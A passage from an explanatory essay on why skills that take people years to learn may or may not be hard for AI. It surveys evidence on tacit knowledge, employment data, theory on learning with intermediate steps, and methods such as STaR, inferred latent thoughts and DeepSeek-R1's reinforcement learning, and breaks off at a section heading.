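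The second comes closest to what happened, although Newman was fairly skeptical of it. He expected that it would still require training on particular tasks, and he was largely right. But progress was faster than his essay suggests. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites figures showing that AI performance on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. Newman correctly identified what was missing from the data but overestimated how hard it would be to supply.

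In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), a post on his blog Wyclif's Dust, David Hugh-Jones made a prediction similar to Newman's. He argued that pretraining makes progress look more general than it is, because web text covers so many subjects. Training a plumber is very different from training an actuary, and people don't easily transfer tacit skills between fields. He therefore expected a "slow grind" in which AI masters one field after another.

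Patel's point about developers hiring experts for each skill supports this view, while Sunday's folding robot is evidence against it, at least for closely related skills.

### Learning tacit knowledge from examples

Some tacit knowledge can be learned from records, such as how to use the symbol *x*. Collins thought that even a list of every past use of *x* couldn't guide anyone's future use of it. But language models have learned from something like a very long part of that list, and they use *x* correctly.

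In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins said that science is more like learning a language or culture than following formulas. Language models are good at learning language from examples, so his comparison may make science sound more suited to them than he intended. But they can't learn from text how a well-made electrode feels if nobody has described or measured it.

Collins later argued that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to individuals. According to Taber's review of his 2010 book, Collins thought this knowledge lets people, but not machines, act in ways that depend on social context. Some models can write a tactful email refusing someone a raise, which weakens this distinction but doesn't show that models understand every social situation.

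#### Know-how from customer-support chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) provides better evidence about know-how that workers gain on the job. The study covered 5,172 customer-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about software. Some of them got an AI tool that suggested replies and linked to technical documents.

The AI company trained the tool on past chats labeled with their results and gave extra weight to chats by top-performing agents. These agents often ask more questions before offering a solution. Managers had found such habits hard to teach and often just told agents to work faster.

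The tool increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Agents with less than a month in the job solved about 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year's experience solved no more than before. The quality of the most experienced agents' chats fell slightly.

New agents solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first. They took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5 an hour without the tool, and two months with it. After five months with the tool, they were solving more than three an hour.

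The agents seem to have learned some of this know-how from the tool. During outages, agents who had used the tool for several months still handled chats faster than before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely improved most. However, outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, and the chats during them may have differed from the usual ones.

This suggests that a model can extract tacit knowledge from records and that people can then learn it faster. But a chat preserves the agent's questions in order and the customer's answers, and its label shows whether the solution worked. A finished product in Newman's sense, such as a polished report on the same problem, might leave out the questions that led to the solution.

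The gains also have possible explanations other than tacit knowledge. The tool's links gave new agents quick access to written knowledge, and its ready-made replies saved typing. Managers chose which agents got the tool first, which could have biased the comparison, although a pilot that assigned about 50 workers at random had similar results.

The study also measured people working with AI rather than AI alone. The human agents followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, so they may have filtered out many bad ones. The experience the tool replaced took months to acquire, while a surgeon's or trial lawyer's takes years, and much less of it may be written down.

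### Employment of young and experienced workers

If AI could learn everything people learn from experience, it should eventually threaten experienced workers as well as beginners. So far, US payroll data show a problem mainly for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026 and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect.

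Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

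To look for an explanation, the economists rated how much occupations rely on codified and tacit knowledge. They based the codified rating mainly on required schooling and the tacit rating mainly on required experience and on-the-job training. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge.

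Human training time includes both schooling and experience. If the pattern reflects what AI can do, a year of schooling and a year of experience don't make a job equally hard for AI. Many measures of training time add the two together, which would hide the difference.

But the evidence about schooling isn't very strong. The link between codified knowledge and young workers' employment is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the share of college graduates. The same adjustment shrinks the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment may also remove some of AI's real effect, since schooling could be why these occupations are exposed. The link between tacit knowledge and experienced workers' employment still holds after the adjustment.

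#### Whether AI caused the gap

Other events could have caused part of the gap. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and by November 2022 their relative employment had returned to about its earlier level. It then fell by roughly another 17 percentage points, so the end of the pandemic boom can't easily explain the whole decline.

Higher interest rates don't seem to explain it either. The evidence on remote work is mixed, because another research team found that it accounted for much of the pattern in different data. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

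Other researchers disagree about how much AI matters. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found that employment declines were associated with AI exposure only among younger workers. But *The Capability Transfer* reports that the OECD thought language models had played a limited role in young people's difficulties. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that some of the hiring trends in another study may have started before ChatGPT.

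The young might also suffer first for the simpler reason that they need someone to hire them, while most experienced workers already have a job. A general slowdown in hiring would therefore hurt young workers more, even if AI could do everybody's work equally well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge this possibility but answer that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where more people start work before age 22.

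#### Wages and the value of experience

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (2026), Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared the wages of experienced workers and beginners in 205 occupations. The median experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners, was 40%. It was below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers.

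He then estimated how wage growth since 2022 differed between occupations with more and less AI exposure:

| Experience premium | Change in wage growth for one standard deviation more AI exposure |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40%, the median | −0.05 points, not clearly different from zero |
| Higher than in 90% of occupations | +0.2 points |

Davis interprets his results to mean that AI replaces codified knowledge but makes tacit knowledge more valuable. The results fit this, though the differences are small compared with the 2.2-point increase in average wage growth over the pre-pandemic trend.

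An experience premium also reflects more than know-how. Experienced lawyers earn more partly because they have built up a list of clients, and because some less successful lawyers have left the profession. AI might raise the pay of lawyers with many clients by letting them serve more of those clients, even if it could match their legal judgment.

Customer service doesn't fit Davis's interpretation well. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research names it as one of two occupations in which employment fell for young workers but held steady or grew for older ones. Yet in the customer-support study, the tool learned from the best agents and helped beginners catch up. If employers valued experienced agents only for their know-how, giving beginners that know-how through a tool should have made the experienced agents less valuable.

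There are several possible reasons why it didn't. Experienced agents may handle cases that the tool can't, or employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. The support study also covered one company's agents, mostly outside the United States, and used a much older model. Employment and wages are therefore only indirect evidence about which tasks are hard for AI.

AI could also reduce the supply of know-how that later models learn from. In the support study, top agents followed the tool's suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond worry that future versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from. Davis describes a similar problem for people, since beginners have traditionally picked up tacit knowledge while doing routine work, and employers have less reason to pay them for that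 work if AI can do it.

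## When missing steps make a skill hard to learn

Computer scientists have studied how much harder learning becomes when the steps behind finished work are missing, mostly in simplified settings where they can prove their results. They compare a learner that gets only inputs and final answers with one that also gets the intermediate steps. Both must then give the right final answer for a new input. Seeing the steps can reduce the number of examples a learner needs or the computation it must do on them, and one reduction can be far larger than the other.

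### Ten hidden positions

Suppose someone secretly picks 10 positions out of 100. Each example is a random string of 100 zeros and ones, labeled odd or even according to the number of ones in the secret positions. The learner has to label new strings. This is a parity problem, and anyone who knows the positions can solve it by counting the ones in them.

A learner that gets only the labels can test each of the roughly 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten positions against the examples. A wrong set predicts the right label half the time, so each example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 54 examples, the chance that any wrong set is left is about one in a thousand. The learner therefore needs few examples, but a computer that tests a million sets per second could take 200 days to find the right one.

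Suppose each example also shows whether the count is odd or even after the first hidden position, after the first two, and so on. This running result changes exactly when the position just added holds a one, so the learner can find the positions one at a time, testing at most 100 candidates for each. That takes at most 1,000 checks, or a millisecond of work, and 20 examples give the same certainty as before.

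Showing the steps reduces the number of examples from 54 to 20, but it reduces the number of checks by a factor of about 17 billion. The steps have to be small, though. If each result covers several new positions, the learner has to search for all of them at once:

| New positions per result | Results shown | Checks, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 24,750 |
| 5 | 2 | 151 million |
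| 10 | 1 (the answer) | 1.7 × 10¹³ |

#### Algebra, noise and gradient descent

A cleverer learner doesn't need the steps at all. Let *s*₁ be 1 if the first position belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't, and so on up to *s*₁₀₀. Each example then gives an equation

*s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + … + *s*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀ = *y* (counting only odd or even)

where the *x*'s are the string and *y* is the label. Adding equations together cancels unknowns, as in school algebra. About 110 random examples almost always determine all 100 unknowns, and solving the equations takes roughly a million simple operations. Missing steps therefore don't make this problem hard for a learner that knows the right method.

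The method breaks down when some labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 20 equations is correct with probability (1 + 0.8²⁰)/2, or 50.6%, barely better than chance. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) notes that nobody knows an efficient way to learn parities from noisy labels in general. Noise matters much less when the learner sees the running results. Even if each result is wrong 10% of the time, the changes between results match the right position 82% of the time and a wrong one 50%, so about 200 examples are enough to tell them apart.

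Neural networks have trouble learning parities even when every label is correct. They learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each meant to reduce the error. This works well when a nearly right answer scores better than a bad one. But with parities, a set that has nine of the ten hidden positions right and one wrong predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, which is no better than chance, so the error gives almost no indication that the set is close.

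### What researchers have proved

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable for a neural network. Their theorem applies to tasks that split into a polynomial number of subtasks, meaning the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each subtask must depend on only a few earlier results. If the training data show the result of every subtask, a simple network can learn the task with a polynomial number of examples and weight updates.

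This covers every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient method, with or without neural networks, can learn all of these functions without the intermediate results. Encryption gives some intuition for why, since each step of a cipher can be simple even though the output looks random to anyone without the key.

During training, the network always receives the correct earlier results, but on a test it has to rely on its own, so mistakes can accumulate. Wies and colleagues showed that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates.

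They also tried parities on a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. With half of the positions hidden, it learned strings of 32 bits easily when the training data included the intermediate results. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps. The proof that gradient descent fails covers only the version that uses all the data for every adjustment. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that a version that uses random samples can learn parities from a specially designed starting point. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the positive result to a transformer with a single layer.

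#### Moving the difficulty into the data

Even very simple models can learn complex tasks this way. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear predictors, which choose the next token from weighted sums of the earlier ones. Such a predictor can't tell in one step whether exactly one of two bits is a one. But if it can write intermediate tokens, it can learn to carry out any efficient computation from a suitable dataset.

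The dataset has to contain a detailed record of the computation, which may be expensive or impossible to collect. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task's length complexity, and he proved a trade-off much like the one in the table above. With fewer, larger steps, parities are exponentially harder to learn for methods such as gradient descent. His theorem therefore doesn't refute Steve Newman's worry about finished work, because much of the difficulty moves from learning the task to recording how someone did it.

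#### Examples and computation

Malach allowed a different rule at every step, but a language model uses the same network for every token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, therefore studied learners that must find one rule and apply it *T* times. They measured the variety of possible rules by the VC dimension, *d*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible combination of yes and no answers comes from some rule in the collection.

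With answers only, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to *d* × *T*, and for some collections of rules it does grow that fast. With the steps shown, it grows at most in proportion to *d* × log *T*. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then proved that when the learner sees the steps, each collection of rules has a fixed limit on the number of examples needed, which does not depend on *T* and so holds even for a chain of 10,000 steps. They also showed that with answers only, almost any growth rate is possible, from none to proportional to *T*.

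Hanneke and colleagues introduce their work by comparing a student who sees only a master's polished proofs with one who also sees the false starts. Their mathematical model is narrower than this comparison, because it includes only the correct steps that a fixed rule produces and no abandoned attempts. It also requires the learner to get only the final answer right. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which one wrong token anywhere in the chain counts as a failure.

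The reduction in examples is also limited. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that, ignoring factors that depend on the required accuracy, learning from answers alone takes at most about *T* times as many examples as learning with steps. But the method in the proof tries every way of filling in the missing steps. For 20 examples with ten binary steps each, there are 2²⁰⁰ ways, or about 10⁶⁰, which is too many for any computer to try.

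The same gap appears for a simple kind of rule that adds up weighted bits and outputs a one if the total is high enough. Joshi and colleagues couldn't establish whether steps reduce the number of examples needed to learn these rules, but they proved that a standard method finds a suitable rule efficiently when it has the steps. Without the steps, no efficient method exists if certain circuits are hard to learn, and common assumptions about encryption imply that they are. In these results, missing steps mainly increase the computation needed for learning, and collecting more finished work wouldn't necessarily help.

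### How far transformers get without writing

A transformer can also work through steps without writing them down, but its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do before it produces the next token.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that require a chain of lookups. For example, if we are told that John is a quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, we can work out when he plays only if we also know that quarterbacks play football. The task alternates *k* times between a fact from the question and one the model must have learned.

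They proved that a transformer with log₂ *k* + 1 layers can do this when *k* is a power of two, because each layer can join two chains that the layer below has already worked out. Four layers are enough for *k* = 8, and 11 for *k* = 1,024. Unlike most language models, their transformer isn't decoder-only. Other researchers have proved that a decoder-only transformer can't efficiently chain as many functions as it has layers. Writing out steps avoids this limit because the model runs through all its layers again for each new token.

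A network may be able to perform a computation and still be unable to learn it. Wang and colleagues showed that if every training example requires the full chain of *k* lookups, either the data or the computation needed for training has to grow exponentially with *k*. This holds for learners that use the data only through averages, a common way to model gradient descent. But if the data also include questions with one, two, four and so on lookups, polynomial amounts of data and computation are enough. These easier questions can come first or be mixed in with the rest, and they don't have to show any intermediate steps, only the answer.

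Experiments support this only in part. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models like GPT-2 on chains of two to four lookups without written steps. The data needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Training on easier questions first reduced the data needed but didn't eliminate the problem.

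### Learning long multiplication

Multiplication is a good test because researchers can generate unlimited examples and check every answer. In 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the learner writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, a middle column can have as many as four products to add, plus a carry that depends on all the columns to its right.

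Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained copies of GPT-2 Small on about 808,000 problems of each size. They trained some copies on answers alone and others with the working included. For a third group, they included the working at first and gradually removed it until the model had to answer directly.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
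| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Working shown | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Working shown, then gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The bottom row shows that the network could do nearly all of this multiplication internally, but it didn't learn how from answers alone. More resources can partly make up for missing steps. A model with 2 billion adjustable numbers, about 17 times as many as GPT-2 Small, reached 95% on four-digit problems and 90% on five-digit problems without showing any working.

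Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside much smaller networks to see what went wrong. A two-layer transformer trained from scratch on four-digit problems, with answers only, got under 1% of the products right but 81% of the individual digits. It learned the digits at both ends but never learned most of the middle ones. A 12-layer version did no better. When the researchers also trained the small network to keep track of each column's running sum internally, it reached 99% accuracy without writing out any steps.

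#### A space between the digits

The way the numbers are written also matters a great deal. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit problems with answers only. It got 1% right when the digits stood next to each other. With a space between the digits, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%.

The spaces may help because they give the network a place to work out each carry before producing a digit. Satariyan and colleagues found the carry represented at these positions, and changing it there often changed the next digit to match. They haven't ruled out that the spaces help simply by allowing more computation, and they ran the version without spaces only once. With written working, the network reached 100% after 13,000 training steps, while the answer-only runs lasted 100,000. Written working therefore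 still made learning faster and more reliable, but the earlier failures didn't prove that the network couldn't learn from answers alone.

Showing some of the working doesn't guarantee success either. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a small model learned to split a multiplication into parts and multiply those correctly. But it had to sum as many as nine numbers in one step, and it scored 0% on multi-digit problems. In one attempt at 983 × 43, it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The paper concludes that six layers aren't enough for such a sum. That is doubtful, since Satariyan's smaller network also had six layers and did comparable sums internally. More likely, the written steps left out the part that was hardest to learn.

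#### When only some examples show the steps

Most text collections contain a few worked solutions among many answers with no steps shown. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) imitated this mix by training transformers to tell whether 50 bits contained an odd number of ones. The models soon got every answer right when 75% of the examples included the running results. With only 25%, their most probable answers were still no better than guesses after about 10 million examples.

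But these models had learned the method. When the researchers sampled the models' answers instead of always taking the most likely token, the models wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and were then correct. Otherwise they guessed and were right half the time, so their overall accuracy was about 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%. The models wrote out the steps by default only once the share of worked examples exceeded about one-third.

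For multiplication, the threshold was closer to one-half. In the hardest case, where the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the examples showed the working, the models failed to learn even from the worked examples in the time available. Except in such cases, brief reinforcement learning usually made the models use the steps consistently. Testing a model's usual answers can therefore underestimate what it has learned from rare examples.

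### What follows for human training time

None of these theorems includes the years a person needs to learn a skill. The chain length *T* is closer to working time, because it counts the steps in doing a task once. The closest match to a person's learning path is the supply of easier problems in the data, which Wang and colleagues found could replace written steps.

Suppose that in the hidden-positions problem no example contains running results, but some examples are labeled only for the first hidden position, others for the first two, and so on up to ten. If the learner knows which kind each example is, it can find the first position from the easiest group, use it to find the second from the next group, and continue. It still needs at most 1,000 checks, but it needs about 200 examples instead of 20 because each example now gives one result rather than ten.

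Someone who is told the ten positions can learn this task in a minute, but learning it from noisy answers alone could be impractical with any known method. People take years to reach calculus, but textbooks cover nearly everything it builds on, so calculus may be easier for a model to learn than this task.

A skill that takes people a long time to learn should be harder for AI mainly when its easier components are also missing from the training data. This is much more likely for surgery than for academic subjects, where teachers have written exercises for each level. Two skills that each take people ten years to learn could therefore require very different amounts of data and computation for a model to learn.

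### Where the theorems stop applying

The theorems are little help in estimating how much data a large language model needs for a particular skill. Many of them concern the worst case, and parity is an unusual task because finding nine of ten hidden positions gains nothing. In most work, a partly correct attempt is better than a bad one. A programmer who fixes one of three bugs, for instance, may pass more tests. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds that models can learn some multi-step problems without seeing the steps if each correct step already improves their chances of success.

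Real written steps are also less uniform than those in the theorems. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose examples come from two correct sources with different styles of reasoning. If it is hard to predict which source covers which questions, learning can remain computationally hard even when every example names its source. The learner can imitate each source separately but can't tell which one to trust on a new question. A small, carefully filtered set of examples in one style can be more useful than a large mixed collection.

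This is also a worst-case result, and variety sometimes helps. *Learning through Internalization* reports that mixing long and short explanations helped models learn tasks that require tracking a changing state. Varying the length may help because shorter explanations require the model to take slightly larger steps, whereas varying the style can train it in incompatible directions.

For much professional work, nobody can supply the steps that the theorems assume. A parity problem has one correct answer and divides obviously into subtasks, but a legal memo can be good in several ways and depends partly on tacit knowledge. Malach's theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists for any efficient computation, but it gives no method for writing one for legal judgment.

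Large models have also already learned many components from other text, whereas most of the networks in these experiments started from scratch. Large models can also use methods that gradient descent wouldn't discover from the examples alone. Given 110 correctly labeled strings, a model that can run code could write a short program that solves the equations and finds the ten hidden positions in less than a second.

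## How AI systems fill in the missing steps

When a collection of human work lacks the steps that the theorems assume, developers look for steps that people have already recorded, have a model reconstruct the missing ones, let a model find its own by trial and error, or pay experts to write or grade the work.

### Steps already on record

Developers can cheaply collect worked solutions, forum threads and program histories already online. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the model behind its R1 reasoning system on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this text included a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had been trained on a significant amount of worked reasoning before DeepSeek trained it to reason. Some of the pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have accidentally learned reasoning steps from them.

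Edit histories, unlike finished files, let the Google tool that Steve Newman described on Am I Stronger Yet? return to earlier parts of a program. When it added an option to filter lines of text, for example, it made the matching changes elsewhere in the file.

Existing records are much better for easy problems than for hard ones. A textbook's solution to a high-school algebra problem shows the steps in about the order a student would take them. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this stops being true for advanced proofs.

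### Reconstructing the missing thoughts

A model can sometimes write the missing steps itself if it knows where they should lead. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with a language model with 6 billion adjustable numbers, thousands of questions with known answers, and ten worked examples. They then repeated this loop:

1. The model reads the worked examples and writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
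2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads there. The program keeps this reasoning too if it ends in the right answer, and removes the hint.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on everything the program kept, and use that copy in the next round.

Without step 3, the model would learn nothing from questions it can't yet solve. This step is like a student looking up an answer and working out why it is right.

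On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the model scored 72.5%. It scored 60.0% when it learned from answers alone, and a model 30 times as large scored 73.0%. In a separate test on addition, the model at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums right, with numbers of up to five digits. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that simple methods like this can still compete with reinforcement learning in some settings.

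The loop needs an answer key, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so a model that guesses will be right a fifth of the time, and the program will keep whatever reasoning came with those correct guesses.

#### Thoughts behind ordinary web pages

Most text has no answer key, but the text itself can serve as one, because a good guess at the author's thoughts should make the next passage easier to predict. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, built a loop on this idea:

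1. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, writes the missing background and reasoning for a small collection of mathematical web pages.
2. The researchers train a much smaller model on these pages. About half the time the thought comes before the passage, which teaches the model to use thoughts. Otherwise it comes afterward, which teaches the model to infer them.
3. The small model writes four possible thoughts for each passage in a larger collection.
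4. A program gives each thought a weight and picks one at random, with heavier thoughts more likely to win.
5. The researchers retrain the original small model on the passages and the chosen thoughts, then return to step 3.

For a thought *Z* and a passage *X*, the weight is

*w* = *p*(*Z*) × *p*(*X* given *Z*) / *q*(*Z* given *X*)

Here *p*(*Z*) is how likely the model was to have the thought before it saw the passage, and *p*(*X* given *Z*) is how well the thought predicts the passage. The last term, *q*, is how likely the model was to propose the thought after seeing the passage.

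The continuity proof that begins with *ε*/5 shows why all this is necessary. A model could "explain" the proof by writing beforehand that *ε*/5 is coming, which predicts the text very well but teaches nothing. With made-up numbers:

| Possible thought | Likely beforehand | Predicts the passage | Likely afterward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor *x*² − 4 and keep *x* + 2 below 5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
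| "The proof will use *ε*/5" | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |

The program would choose the real scratch work about 98% of the time, because hardly anyone would think of *ε*/5 out of nowhere.

To measure how much such thoughts help, Ruan and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini write all of them. They gave each version of the small model the same total amount of training, then tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems:

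| Training text | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 480 million tokens, repeated about 16 times | 5.7% |
| 8 billion tokens of fresh text | 11.2% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning added | 19.4% |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

The model trained with inferred thoughts did better than one trained on nearly 17 times as much original text. Some of that advantage must come from GPT-4o-mini, which had far more mathematical knowledge than the small model. The full loop is a better test because the small model generates its own thoughts after the first step, and it kept improving for at least three rounds. But Ruan and colleagues tested the loop only with mathematical text and a model with 1.1 billion adjustable numbers. Their results don't establish that it would recover a judge's reasons from a court opinion.

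#### Adding thoughts on a larger scale

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*. They asked a model to simulate an expert's thoughts about each document and added the result to the end. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the thoughts and one without. Because the thoughts took up space, the model with the thoughts was trained on only about a third as many documents, yet it solved 50.1% of a set of grade-school word problems, against 19.2% for the other. It needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same performance.

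These gains depend partly on reinforcement learning, because the model that wrote the thoughts had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But they show that developers can take steps discovered in one place and add them back into ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues also found that documents for experts received shorter thoughts than those for undergraduates. They suggest that expert texts contain more specialized concepts without necessarily requiring more reasoning. If so, experts spend some of their additional years of training learning concepts, which a model can often get from other documents. Reconstructing hidden steps matters less for those years.

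More recent work reconstructs longer processes. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) starts from finished software and recreates the planning, the tool use, and the order in which someone might have written the files. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a teacher model insert thoughts at suitable points in a text. The reconstructed steps are plausible but may differ from what people actually did. A model can still learn from them if they work.

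### Finding steps by trial and error

The 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad included a problem about a "windmill", a line that turns around one of a set of points until it hits another, which becomes the new center. Contestants had to show that some choice of starting point and line makes the windmill use every point as a center infinitely many times. The proof takes only a few sentences. It starts with a line that splits the other points about equally, and depends on this balance lasting as the line turns.

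Xiang and colleagues report that only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem, and that those who did experimented a lot with drawings. Most of the others tried standard tools that didn't help. The solution is easy to find online, but it is harder to find discussions of why the standard tools fail. The problem requires little advanced knowledge, so it was difficult for people mainly because they had to search for an approach that worked.

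Xiang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on written solutions learns only the last stage of solving a hard problem. They note that most language models of the time wrote solutions about as long as published human ones. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, was the exception, and its lead over the others generally grew as the problems got harder. This fits their explanation, though o1 also differed from those models in other ways. A model that has to search for a solution itself needs some way to tell which attempts succeed.

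#### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero could learn Go without human games because the rules determine who has won. For any position, its neural network gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore many continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's moves and the game's actual winner, which made later searches stronger.

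The network started with random numbers, so this method can create a skill from almost nothing. A game between two terrible players still has a winner, which provides useful feedback, but a beginner trying to prove a difficult theorem may fail every time and learn very little.

#### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used a similar approach for problems in mathematics, programming and logic, but without a separate search program. It started with its pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned as follows:

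1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question, each with reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program checks each answer against the known one, or runs the code on tests. It also checks that the attempt has the right format, but not whether the reasoning is good.
3. The training procedure compares each attempt with the other 15. It makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's "advantage", which is

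(its score − the average score of the 16) / the standard deviation of the 16 scores

Suppose four attempts are right and score 1, while 12 are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Because right attempts are rarer, each one has more influence than a wrong one. If all 16 had been wrong, every score would have equaled the average, and the model would have learned nothing about how to solve the problem.

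DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, with about 16 attempts per question, or 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how during this stage.

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning could solve any task that a program can check well, "regardless of its complexity for humans". This is close to saying that human training time doesn't matter once there is a checker. It goes too far, because the model also has to succeed occasionally before training can reinforce its successes:

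| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

Theory supports this qualification. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* cites a proof that, in many cases, reinforcement learning works only if the starting model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability. It also cites a more encouraging result that, in some settings, learning from final answers is harder than learning from the steps by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the reasoning.

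### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning makes models more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them to solve new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

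A made-up example with two problems shows how the result can depend on *k*. The "base model" is the model before reinforcement learning.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion adjustable numbers was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. They concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already find, an effect researchers call sharpening.

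Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound attempt for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess rarely passes all the tests.

In the same study, by contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. This supports the view that missing steps matter, because the model learned things from a better solver's steps that it had not learned from its own trial and error.

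#### Evidence for sharpening in 2026

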